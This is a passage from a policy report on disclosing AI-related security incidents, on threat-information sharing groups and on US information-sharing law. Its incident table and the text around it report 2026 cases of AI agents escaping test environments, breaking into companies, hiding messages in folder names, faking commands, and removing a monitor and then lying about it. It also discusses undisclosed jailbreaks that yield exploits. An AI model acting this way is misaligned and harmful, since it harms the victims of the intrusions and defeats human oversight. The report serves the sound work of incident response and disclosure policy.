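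Publication can also be the safer choice when attackers already know of the flaw. Suppose so many attackers knew of the unpatched flaw that they would break into 5% of the companies even if the finder stayed silent. Secrecy would then lead to 50 break-ins and publication to 40. Something like this happened with Dirty Frag, where waiting the agreed five days made little sense once other people had published.

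### What changes when a model is involved

The same comparison of harms applies to restricted models, but the time a fix takes can be very different. A software flaw exists in every copy of the program, so thousands of organisations have to install the patch. A restricted model usually runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, so one company can cancel a login for everyone in minutes. But a weakness in the model's safeguards may have no definite fix, and may never be repaired.

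Sharing indicators quickly usually helps defenders more than attackers. The intruder already knows which addresses and account names they used, and other attackers gain little from a list of them, while any defender with the right logs can search for them immediately. The main risk is that the intruder will destroy evidence or change addresses. That can justify waiting a few hours, or sending the indicators privately first, while the developer cuts off the intruder's access. Waiting months is too long because companies eventually delete the logs that defenders would need to search.

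Some indicators can themselves be used in an attack. If a developer publishes a stolen password that still works, any reader can use it to log in. The developer should first tell the password's owner to change it, and can then publish the account name without the password.

Publication needs only a short delay when one company can close the access route, as with the route outsiders reportedly used to reach Mythos Preview in April. Describing the route while it is open helps more people get in, and no other company can close it. Once it is closed, the description is useful mainly to other developers, who can check for the same weakness.

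Anthropic's reason for withholding software flaws doesn't apply to such a route. No customer has to install anything, so the danger ends when the company confirms it has closed the route. But if several developers use the same vendor, the first to close the route should warn the others privately and give them a few days before it publishes. That is still much shorter than the 90 days a volunteer maintainer might need.

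The hardest case is a safeguard bypass that nobody can quickly fix. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that reliably gets a model to write working exploits. The developer may block that exact wording within a day and find that a small variation still works. Hospitals and banks can't repair the model. They can only improve their own defences, which they can do without seeing the prompt. Publishing it would therefore help attackers immediately but help almost no defenders.

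How many attackers the published details would help depends on who can access the model. A trick that works only on Mythos would help vetted users and anyone with a stolen login. If it also worked on Fable, the public counterpart of Mythos, anyone could try it.

The researcher should still tell the developer at once, and soon afterwards tell other developers, who may be able to test whether the bypass works on their own models. The public can safely learn that a bypass exists, what it allows and which models it affects. A hospital that knows attackers can now get working exploits from a public model has a reason to install patches faster, and a customer can decide whether to rely on the developer's safeguards.

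This kind of secrecy has no natural end, because there may never be a patch after which the details can be published. A developer could use that to hide an embarrassing weakness for years. To prevent this, the researcher and the developer could agree on a date, perhaps 60 days away, to review whether the wording was still dangerous. They could check the developer's records to see whether many unconnected accounts were already using the trick. If so, keeping the wording secret would protect very little, and outside researchers might find a better defence if they could study it.

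### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most important missing figure is the number of successful break-ins before and after publication. *Windows of Vulnerability*, a study of how attacks on a flaw rise and fall over time, gives two reasons this number is hard to get. Most organisations don't want to report a compromised system because they fear bad publicity, and once an intruder fully controls a machine, it may be impossible to tell how they got in. Mitra and Ransbotham's alerts avoid the first problem because they come directly from monitoring equipment, but they can't show which attempts succeeded.

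CrowdStrike could make its figure more useful, without naming any customer, by publishing how many flaws had a public exploit that nobody used. That would show how often publication is followed by any attacks. It could also publish how much exploitation began before the exploit became public, to show how often attackers already knew how to exploit the flaw.

Developers have better data on jailbreaks than anyone had on software flaws. When somebody publishes a jailbreak, the developer can measure how many accounts tried it in the week before and the week after, how often it worked, and how long a fix held. A few dozen such cases, including some where the finder published only a general description, would give a fair idea of how much publishing the exact wording adds to the harm. Anthropic and OpenAI could release these figures without repeating the jailbreaks.

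For indicators, the people who receive a warning would have to report back, for example on whether they searched, how long it took, whether they found a match, and whether the intruder was still active. A sharing group could also run a small experiment by sending warnings to a random half of its members two days before the rest and comparing how many intrusions each half caught. Delaying warnings about a live attack would be unfair, so the group could use less urgent ones about old addresses, where a two-day delay would do little harm.

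## Whether closed sharing groups deliver useful information

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from auditors and researchers who have counted what passed through older exchanges. Most of these were much larger and more open than the Frontier Model Forum's six-member exchange, so only some of their problems apply to sharing information about restricted models.

### The US government's automated exchange

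CISA set up Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. A participant's software sends an indicator to CISA, which removes the sender's name and passes the indicator to other participants' software in real time. Joining is free and voluntary, and a private company only has to sign the terms of use. AIS is therefore a better test of large-scale sharing than of sharing among people who trust each other.

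The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reviews the exchange every two years. The 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, covers 2023 and 2024 and includes counts for earlier years. The totals below include indicators and some defensive measures, such as detection rules.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Items shared |
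|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The volume depended on very few contributors. It collapsed in 2022 because one federal participant stopped sending data, after having sent about nine million items. It recovered in 2024 mainly because a cybersecurity platform joined that March and began passing on data from its own customers. That platform supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. Even that figure probably overstates the number of different indicators, because the totals add the collections together and count an indicator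 twice if it was sent to both.

Early growth in CISA's information-sharing system didn't bring better information. DHS Office of Inspector General (2020), which reviewed 2017 and 2018, told CISA to improve quality by getting participants to share more, finishing system upgrades and hiring staff. Participation rose in 2019 and 2020, but CISA made limited progress on quality (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2022). According to a passage quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*, the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats".

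The 2025 audit is more positive about quality, but on limited evidence. The auditors checked 34 unclassified items out of more than 11 million and found them timely and adequate. Of the 135 participants they asked for views, only ten replied, all private organisations, and they called AIS useful. Participants who had stopped paying attention to the feed had the least reason to reply.

CISA officials told the auditors that participants had less trouble with the volume of indicators than with finding the ones relevant to their own industry. A hospital's security equipment may have room for only a limited number of indicators, so an unsorted list of millions is of little use to it. CISA now scores each indicator to help recipients decide which to use.

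CISA also tried a much more exclusive channel, sharing 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small number of infrastructure companies in 2023. It shut the service that December after concluding that the indicators cost more in technology and staff than their assumed successes justified. It shared no classified indicators in 2024.

AIS costs about $1 million a month. The audit counts participants and indicators but not the attacks that recipients stopped, so it can't show whether the money was well spent. CISA agreed to evaluate the costs and benefits and set a deadline of June 2026.

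### How much one source can see

Researchers have had more success measuring what individual sources miss. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file fingerprints, using data mostly from December 2017 to July 2018. The feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators, came from public sources, paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform on which hundreds of organisations shared threat data.

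The feeds had little in common. Of the addresses listed for scanning other people's networks, 73% appeared in only one feed. So did 88% of those listed for password-guessing attempts and over 97% of those in the other categories, which included spam and malware distribution.

Such low overlap suggests that most feeds miss much of what they are supposed to list. If 100 addresses were sending spam and two feeds each listed 90 of them, the feeds would share at least 80. Two feeds with almost nothing in common can't both list most of the spamming addresses, unless their operators define spam differently.

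Accuracy was harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses, so the researchers looked for entries that were clearly wrong or unsafe to block. Of the 47 address feeds, 33 contained at least one address that had been unreachable over the internet throughout the previous week. Very popular websites used addresses listed in 21 of the feeds, so a company that automatically blocked every entry in one of those feeds would have cut its staff off from legitimate sites.

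ThreatExchange's members got information that was hard to find elsewhere, but they still had to check it. One of its feeds listed about 30,700 addresses linked to malicious software, and 99.9% of them appeared in no other feed in that category. About 2% of those added during the study were unreachable. Another of its feeds was among the smallest in the study, yet it reported addresses that also appeared in other feeds as quickly as several feeds that added more than ten times as many addresses a day.

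Expensive threat intelligence services also have incomplete coverage. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors. Such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those attackers appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it more than a month after the other on average, though this figure is based on only a few dozen cases.

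The vendors' indicators overlapped even less with four large open feeds. Those feeds listed nearly 188,000 addresses in one month, and only 13 of the vendors' indicators from the surrounding five months were among them.

The researchers also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. They mostly valued a short, well-chosen list because it saved their analysts' time, and worried much less about what it left out. Nine of the 14 also used information shared by peers. One, who led an intelligence team at an oil and gas company, said a network of companies in the same industry often had information before paid vendors did. This is the most direct support for closed groups in any of these studies, but it is one person's impression.

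Low overlap between sources is a strong argument for sharing information about restricted models, since an attacker may use more than one developer's models. It also means that a recipient can rarely confirm a warning independently. A bank can compare two vendors' lists of suspicious addresses, but it has no second source for checking Anthropic's description of what an intruder asked Mythos to do.

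### The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition

In March 2020, Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at Sophos, founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group to fight criminals exploiting the pandemic. It had more than 4,000 members within about three months. Unlike a closed group, it let anyone join its main discussion space and download its list of malicious web domains for free. About 100 volunteers whose identities the organisers had checked could also use private channels.

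Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) joined the coalition openly as researchers for *Helping hands* and tracked its members' contributions. By July, 738 people had access to the platform for submitting indicators, but only 47 had submitted any, and ten of those made 90% of the submissions. Activity in the discussion space peaked less than two weeks after the launch, and by July members were posting fewer than ten public messages a day.

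Only 5.14% of the domains that users submitted reached the published list. To keep out mistakes, the coalition checked each domain on VirusTotal, which combines the results of 84 security scanners. It added a domain straight to the list if at least ten scanners flagged it, dropped it if fewer than four did, and reviewed the rest manually. Commercial security companies supplied nearly everything on the list.

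The check kept errors low. In a sample of 250 newly listed domains, the researchers judged only three legitimate, though most of the sites were already offline when they looked. The check also filtered out much of the new information, because a domain had to be widely known before the coalition would warn people about it. Browser makers, domain registries and other defenders had acted against 58.4% of the listed domains before the coalition listed them.

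The coalition did better on COVID-19, its original subject. Other defenders had already acted against only 25.1% of the domains related to COVID-19, so the coalition's warning was the first or only one for most of them. But these domains made up just 1.4% to 3.6% of the list. Much of the rest consisted of generic phishing sites, which established defences already targeted.

These results help in judging the founder's claim, in Sophos' *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020), that the coalition's infrastructure had protected users from attacks "millions of times". Many people used the list, since the coalition counted over 60,000 addresses downloading it by May. But a count of blocked connections would include those that a browser or another security product would have blocked anyway.

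A rule that ten sources must agree would do more harm in a group for restricted models. When OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026, nobody outside the company had the relevant logs. A group that waited for a second developer to confirm the behaviour might have waited until July. Such a group would do better to share a single developer's report at once, marked as unconfirmed, and ask the other developers to look for the same behaviour. The coalition eventually did something similar when it lowered the threshold for industry sources it trusted.

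### What the Conficker Working Group achieved and missed

The Conficker Working Group was closer to the closed group that supporters have in mind. Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it infected millions of Windows machines from November 2008. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network that the worm's author could control remotely. Each day the machines tried to get new instructions from 250 web domains whose names the worm generated with a formula. Security researchers worked out the formula and began registering or blocking each day's domains before the author could use them.

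This took cooperation between competitors and across borders. Microsoft, antivirus companies and academics worked with the organisations that manage domain names, including ICANN, the worldwide coordinator, which waived its fees. When a new version of the worm raised the number of domains to 50,000 a day, the group had less than three weeks to arrange for operators in more than 100 countries to block them.

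The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review of the effort commissioned by DHS, draws on interviews with 15 members of the working group. Nearly all of them thought they had achieved their main aim of keeping Conficker's author from using the botnet for a major attack. That is hard to prove, because nobody knows who the author was or what they intended. The members also reviewed the draft, so the report is partly the working group's judgement of itself.

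It also describes the group's failures. In March 2009, the group missed three domains through human error, and the malware's author used them to update infected machines to the new version. Nearly a million machines received that version despite the group's work. Volunteers with full-time jobs had too little time to check the lists twice, and no one could order them to. Some members thought two or three paid staff might have prevented such mistakes.

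The group did much worse at cleaning infected machines, and at least five million remained infected. Rodney Joffe, the group's director, said of the result in Help Net Security's *Conficker*, "The operation was a complete success, unfortunately the patient died". Members described the cleanup in terms such as "absolute failure".

Blocking domains worked because a limited number of organisations could do it and each knew exactly what to block. Cleaning the machines depended on millions of owners, many of whom had ignored Microsoft's patch, and on internet providers that the group contacted haphazardly. Incidents with restricted models are much the same, in that a developer can quickly cancel a stolen login but can't patch other companies' software.

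Members also struggled with the group's size. Hundreds of people and organisations joined in March, which slowed decisions and strained trust. But leaving people out also caused problems, because the group couldn't block domains in a country whose operator wasn't included. One member said, "At some point you have to give information to those you don't trust." A developer has to do this from the start if its model has broken into a company it has never dealt with.

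Members said they passed information to US officials but received little or nothing back, except through personal contacts. The review also says that some companies wanted to use records of infected machines to sell clean-up services, so the group stored shared data at Georgia Tech under agreed rules. A similar arrangement could reassure AI developers that a competitor's product team won't see their reports.

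### Why members take without giving

Most participants in these exchanges received far more than they sent. Some had good reasons. Federal agencies told CISA that they lacked the skills to produce anything original, or that policy only let them share within their own sector. Others didn't want to spend staff time preparing information for outsiders. That last reason would apply even in a group of competent, well-meaning members, as an example with invented numbers shows.

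In a hypothetical sharing group of ten firms, preparing and sending a report costs a firm 100, counting staff time, legal review and the risk of embarrassment. Each of the other nine gains 30 from reading it. The report is therefore worth 270 to the group, but the firm that sends it bears the whole cost and gains nothing from it. Whatever the others do, a firm is 100 better off if it sends nothing and reads their reports. If all ten reason this way, nobody shares, and each firm misses the net gain of 170 it would have had if everyone did.

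Suppose the group now lets only contributors read the reports. The table shows how the result for one firm depends on how many of the other nine share.

| Others who share | The firm shares | It stays silent, and everyone receives | It stays silent, and only contributors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 120 | 0 |
| 9 | 170 | 270 | 0 |

With nine others sharing, the firm would now lose a net benefit of 170 by staying silent, so it shares. But the rule doesn't help a group get started, because a firm that expects three or fewer others to share still does better by staying silent. At least five firms have to commit together before each of them does better by sharing.

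Some real groups apply such a rule, including the Cyber Threat Alliance, which requires minimum contributions. In their study of the COVID-19 coalition, Bouwman and colleagues point out that these rules keep out organisations with too little to contribute, so the benefits go mostly to companies. A rural hospital, for example, may badly need a warning but have nothing to offer in return.

The rule also assumes that members need each other's reports about equally. Suppose one of the ten firms develops a restricted model and the other nine are its customers. The developer's report is still worth 30 to each customer and still costs 100 to send. But the developer already has most of the evidence, so each customer's report is worth only 5 to it. If the group excludes the developer, it loses nine reports worth 45 in total. That is less than the 100 it would cost to send its own report, so it accepts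 exclusion. The customers can keep sharing with each other, but without the developer's report, which they wanted most.

The group could try to cut the cost of sharing with a standard form and a lawyer's advance approval. If the cost fell below 45, the developer would take part. The customers could also offer something besides information. If each effectively paid 10 for the report, the developer would come out 35 ahead and each customer would still gain 20. A bank with enough bargaining power could do this by making prompt warnings a condition of its contract.

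The imbalance isn't permanent, because outsiders sometimes have evidence a developer needs. In July, for example, Hugging Face had the evidence OpenAI needed to connect its own agents to the break-in. But a developer can't know in advance which outsider will have such evidence, so the chance of needing it is only a weak reason to share with all of them.

Reciprocity should work better between developers. Anthropic and OpenAI run similar tests, face some of the same intruders and can learn from each other's failures. On this reasoning, the Forum's narrow membership suits reciprocal sharing, while customers and victims need some other basis for getting information from the developer. But sharing costs more between rivals. A report that costs Anthropic 100 in staff time might cost it another 300 if it also helped OpenAI win a customer. The Forum's limits on how members use shared information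 are meant to reduce that extra cost.

### Figures that would test the Forum's claims

The Frontier Model Forum claims that its exchange has led to improvements but has not published any counts. A total alone would be weak evidence that the exchange is useful, since AIS grew almost tenfold in a year because one company joined. A few other figures would be more informative, and the Forum could publish most of them without describing any incident.

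| Figure | What it would show | Comparison from older exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports from the largest sender | Whether the exchange depends on one member | 89% of AIS's public collection in 2024 |
| Share of reports that told recipients something new | Whether members learn what they couldn't learn elsewhere | Other defenders had already acted against 58.4% of the COVID-19 coalition's domains |
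| Typical time from discovery to warning | Whether warnings arrive in time to use | Over a month between two paid vendors, for the few indicators they shared |
| Share of reports after which a recipient found an intrusion or changed a safeguard | Whether anyone acts on the warnings | AIS auditors got feedback from 10 of 135 participants |
| Share of later-publicised incidents that members had already reported privately | What members hold back | None of the exchanges above |

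Recipients would have to supply some of these figures, which they often failed to do in the older exchanges. The Forum has only six members, so it could ask each one, a few weeks after every serious report, what it had done in response. This would have been impractical for AIS, which handled millions of indicators.

There might be few reports, but that alone would not be a failure. One general description of OpenAI's July incident led Anthropic to find three break-ins of its own, and ten such reports a year would be more useful than a million addresses that most recipients already block.

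The last figure in the table would be the easiest for outsiders to interpret, but members would find it the hardest to publish because it would show when they had stayed silent. The Forum could start with the summer of 2026 by saying whether any member had told the others, before 21 July, that its agents were getting out of their test environments.

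## Whether companies share without legal protection or a legal duty

If a Forum member admitted that it had kept quiet before 21 July, anyone suing the company could quote the admission in court. They could also quote much of what security teams would like a developer to write down after an incident. For most incidents in 2026, no law clearly required the developer to publish anything, and the main US law protecting companies that share threat information was narrow and close to expiring.

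### When each party learned of the 2026 cases

The cases below include tests by developers and by other organisations. For comparison, they also include some cases that may have involved only public models. "Unknown" means the date or source is not established.

| Case | Happened | Developer or tester knew | Affected party learned | Public learned | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
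| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | Unknown, after the August discovery | By September | Anthropic |
| Outsiders using Mythos Preview | From 7 April | Unknown | Unknown | 21 April | Bloomberg |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one of three not reached by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unknown | 10 September | Unknown | Unknown |
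| OpenAI agent taking hospital data from a government website | June | August or September | Unknown | Mid-October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI model spending from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Unknown | Mid-October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | Detected it without OpenAI | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agents on public wikis | Unknown | Before publication, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Outside researchers |
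| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Early August | The institute |
| Meta's model at an outside firm | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Unknown |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI agents weakening their monitors | 3 and 6 October | 6 October for the second | No outside party | 20 October | OpenAI |
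| Gemini agents at Epoch AI | 20 October | Unknown | Noticed the activity itself | By 16 November | Epoch AI and the tester |
| A researcher's AI tool at WorkOS | From 25 October | Unknown | 30 October, noticed it itself | November | Probably WorkOS |

Two of the rows may describe the same event. Forlini reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). OpenAI did not immediately tell her which website, so it could have been the Medicare portal.

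Victims waited a long time to hear from the company responsible. Anthropic sent its notices on 27 July, at least 88 days after its earliest April break-in. OpenAI notified the Australian government at least 72 days after the access to the Medicare portal, and notified the startup Parse a day after that, also about events in June. These two OpenAI notices were probably part of a larger batch, since the company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

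Companies moved much faster once they had recognised an incident. Anthropic notified the victims three days after identifying the first three break-ins, and the public three days later. It also gave the operators of the public software library to which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package the indicators they needed. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after making the connection. It was slower with less prominent cases, taking 14 days after discovery to disclose that an agent had removed its own monitor and between 12 and 45 days to disclose the cryptocurrency payment.

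In the cases with usable dates, most of the delay came before the company knew what had happened, so lawyers can't have caused that part of the delay by holding back a notice. But the companies supplied these dates themselves, and the date on which a company "knew" is open to argument. For example, some of OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in May but didn't understand what it meant. Fear of liability could also make a company less willing to search old records, because it might find something it then has to deal with.

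The two outside cases since October came to light in different ways. In one, Trajectory Labs, a research company, told AI agents to find official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to stop. On 20 October about 40 of the agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy and a message line for them. In three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

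WorkOS, a US technology company, noticed unusually heavy traffic on 30 October, five days after the first confirmed access. By then an AI hacking tool called ARTEX had finished copying customers' contact details and sales conversations. A security researcher came forward and told WorkOS that the tool had escaped his test environment. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that he handed over technical evidence, which WorkOS and an outside forensic firm checked. Neither tester was a large AI developer, so a promise by OpenAI or Anthropic to disclose its own incidents would not have covered either case.

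### What discourages companies from disclosing

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, creates crimes and also lets the victim of a break-in sue. In June 2026 an executive order also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management* presents both as tools for victims, but the same analysis would give a developer reason to be careful. Liability under the hacking law generally depends on what someone intended or knew, and how that applies when a model chose the target is unsettled. A plaintiff would want evidence such as a memo showing that staff saw an earlier warning and let the test continue.

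Regulators can open an inquiry after a company voluntarily describes an incident, as OpenAI found when state attorneys general told it to preserve documents. Investors can also claim that the company's earlier assurances about its security misled them. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, alleging that they had misled investors in this way, and quoted employees' candid internal messages in its complaint. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025, after two years of litigation.

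OpenAI gave a different explanation for not disclosing that its agents were using public wikis. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had considered this similar to misbehaviour it had already described. It added that AI companies "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, especially when it doesn't look like a conventional security incident. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI was discussing the question with dozens of government agencies. OpenAI's explanation is convenient, but existing reporting formats are in fact poorly suited to agents' behaviour.

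The evidence may also belong partly to a contractor. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), an article for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, accuses the testing firm Irregular of not sharing how bad its problem was. Irregular tests models for several developers, so a full account from one client could expose another.

### How lawyers limit written findings

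Two rules of US law let a company keep some documents out of a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared because the company expects litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, but an analyst's written explanation of why the defences failed can be much more damaging than a set of logs. Companies therefore often have an outside law firm hire the investigators, so that the report counts as work done for the lawyers.

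Companies can't always keep an investigator's report confidential in a lawsuit. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by the security company Mandiant to customers who were suing it. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and the court found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with regulators and dozens of employees. A cautious lawyer could conclude that investigators should write less and that fewer people should read it.

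*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, is based on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements in writing, limited their direct contact with the client's staff, and kept the investigators' conclusions from most of the people who ran the client's systems. Lawyers also frequently refused to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police, and increasingly asked for no final report.

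A company that follows this advice has little to send a sharing group. It may also repeat the mistake, because its engineers never read the explanation. The three researchers suggest letting a company protect the confidentiality of its breach response without routing everything through lawyers, while requiring it to hand over certain evidence.

The interviews show that these practices exist and why people adopt them, but not how common they are, since the participants' cases were not a random sample of breaches. Investigators may also blame lawyers for the lack of a report when the client didn't want to pay for one. The study also predates the incidents of 2026, in which the developers behaved rather differently. OpenAI published a long report on its own missed warnings, and Anthropic used language that many breach lawyers would have deleted, writing that it was approaching the repairs "as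 if the responsibility were ours alone".

Outsiders cannot tell what the lawyers removed. Anthropic may redact legally privileged material from METR's reports, so an analysis written for Anthropic's lawyers could be redacted from an outside investigator's report too.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress tried to reduce some of these risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act covers defensive measures, which detect or block threats (a detection rule, for example), and cyber threat indicators. It defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" scouting of a network, a security flaw, a way of defeating a security control, the remote control of hacked machines, or the harm an incident caused. This definition is broader than the usual technical one because it includes attackers' methods.

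A company that follows the Act's rules gets several protections. Nobody can successfully sue it for sharing an indicator or for monitoring its own systems, which might otherwise break wiretapping law. Competitors may exchange indicators without violating antitrust law. If the company sends an indicator to the federal government, it keeps its legal privilege and trade-secret protection, and the public can't obtain the material through a records request. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) adds that the Act overrides conflicting state laws, which companies value because a single incident can involve many states.

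To be protected, a company must first remove personal information that it knows has no direct bearing on the threat. When it shares with the federal government, it generally has to use approved channels to be safe from lawsuits. The Act lets federal agencies use shared indicators to prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud, although Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarises it as limiting them to cybersecurity purposes. If a developer's own agent broke into another company, prosecutors could therefore use what the developer shared, and an executive order directs them to prioritise such cases.

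Under the Act, the security company whose credentials Claude took could not sue Anthropic for passing an indicator to other defenders, but it could still sue over the break-in. The Act also does not require companies to share indicators, or to warn anyone after receiving one. For a developer at fault, the risk of being sued for sharing may be the least important reason to stay silent.

### Whether an account of an agent's behaviour qualifies

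The Act defines a threat as an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the system's security or the data on it. This definition does not require a human attacker, so an AI agent's break-in should count. Other parts of an incident account are harder to classify, and there seems to be no court ruling to go by. The table follows a plain reading of the Act, but a court might read it differently.

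| What a developer might share | Does it qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The address or stolen key an agent used | Yes | It identifies the intrusion |
| The route out of the test environment | Yes | It describes how the agent defeated a security control |
| Agents passing messages in folder names | Probably | It describes a method, although no flaw was involved |
| Transcripts in which an agent faked its commands | In part | Only what is necessary to describe the threat qualifies |
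| How training had rewarded cheating | Doubtful | It explains the cause but does not help to identify an attack |
| A new model's skill at attacking networks | Probably not | Nothing has happened yet |
| A user who only broke consumer terms of service | No | The Act excludes this |

Frontier Model Forum members exchange information in three categories. Attempts to reach a model fit the Act well, weaknesses in models fit it in many cases, and capabilities of concern mostly don't fit it. Yet an antitrust exemption would help most with capabilities of concern, because warnings to competitors about them most resemble commercial news.

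On 16 October three federal bodies published voluntary guidance on "SI control incidents", a category closer to what happened in 2026 than anything in the 2015 Act (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI). According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, these are incidents in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits on their task or human oversight. Astra's removal of a monitor from a user's code easily fits that definition, whereas under the 2015 Act a lawyer would have to argue that deleting the monitor was an effort to harm the system's security. But the guidance gives no legal protection to a company that reports such an incident.

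A pending amendment may not close the gap. Section 1706 of the House's defence bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* says it would also address AI "deployed strictly for cybersecurity purposes". That phrase fits a tool that detects intruders better than a model that has itself broken into a system. Congress could close the gap by adding uninstructed actions by AI agents to the list of what an indicator may describe.

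### The Act in December 2026 and its earlier lapses

On 4 December 2026 the Act was still in force but due to expire a week later. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress had renewed it three times since, each time in a funding bill.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| To 30 January 2026 | In force under a stopgap |
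| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| To 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending bill |
| To 11 December 2026 | In force under another stopgap |

The House's defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November in support. Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also wanted a long renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who wants the same bill to address free-speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

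On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that negotiators had not finished the text and were still arguing over money for the war with Iran. Funding talks centred on a stopgap lasting into late March (The Ritz Herald, *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*, 2026). Earlier stopgaps had also extended the Act, so another short extension looked more likely than a ten-year one.

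The first lapse in legal protection lasted six weeks. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says the effect on sharing "appears to have been limited", but gives no figures. Even if that is right, such a short lapse is weak evidence of what companies would do if they lost protection permanently. They already had contracts and habits in place, and engineers could leave automatic feeds running without asking a lawyer. Many companies also probably expected Congress to restore the law, which it later did retroactively.

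CISA could provide better evidence by publishing how many participants in its automated exchange sent indicators each week in autumn 2025. Those counts would be stronger evidence of how companies share routine malware reports than of whether a developer would admit that its model had attacked someone.

A longer lapse could do more harm now than it would have a year ago. The administration has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for software flaws found with AI. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the administration itself has said Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections.

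### The White House task force

On 12 November the president's AI task force discussed how to get infrastructure companies to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief and the group's vice chair, also reported progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents.

In the administration's statement, the two ideas apply to different companies. Banks and power companies would get reassurance, while AI developers would get a standard to meet. The statement did not mention legal protection for a developer that reports its own model. The omission may be deliberate, since the public has less reason to protect a developer whose model broke into a company than to protect that company. But the developer can usually explain the incident better, so protecting only victims would leave much of the evidence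 with developers.

Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı* reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. That makes the report due around 12 February 2027. The task force can recommend protection from lawsuits, but only Congress can stop private parties from suing under federal law.

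### Researchers and employees who report

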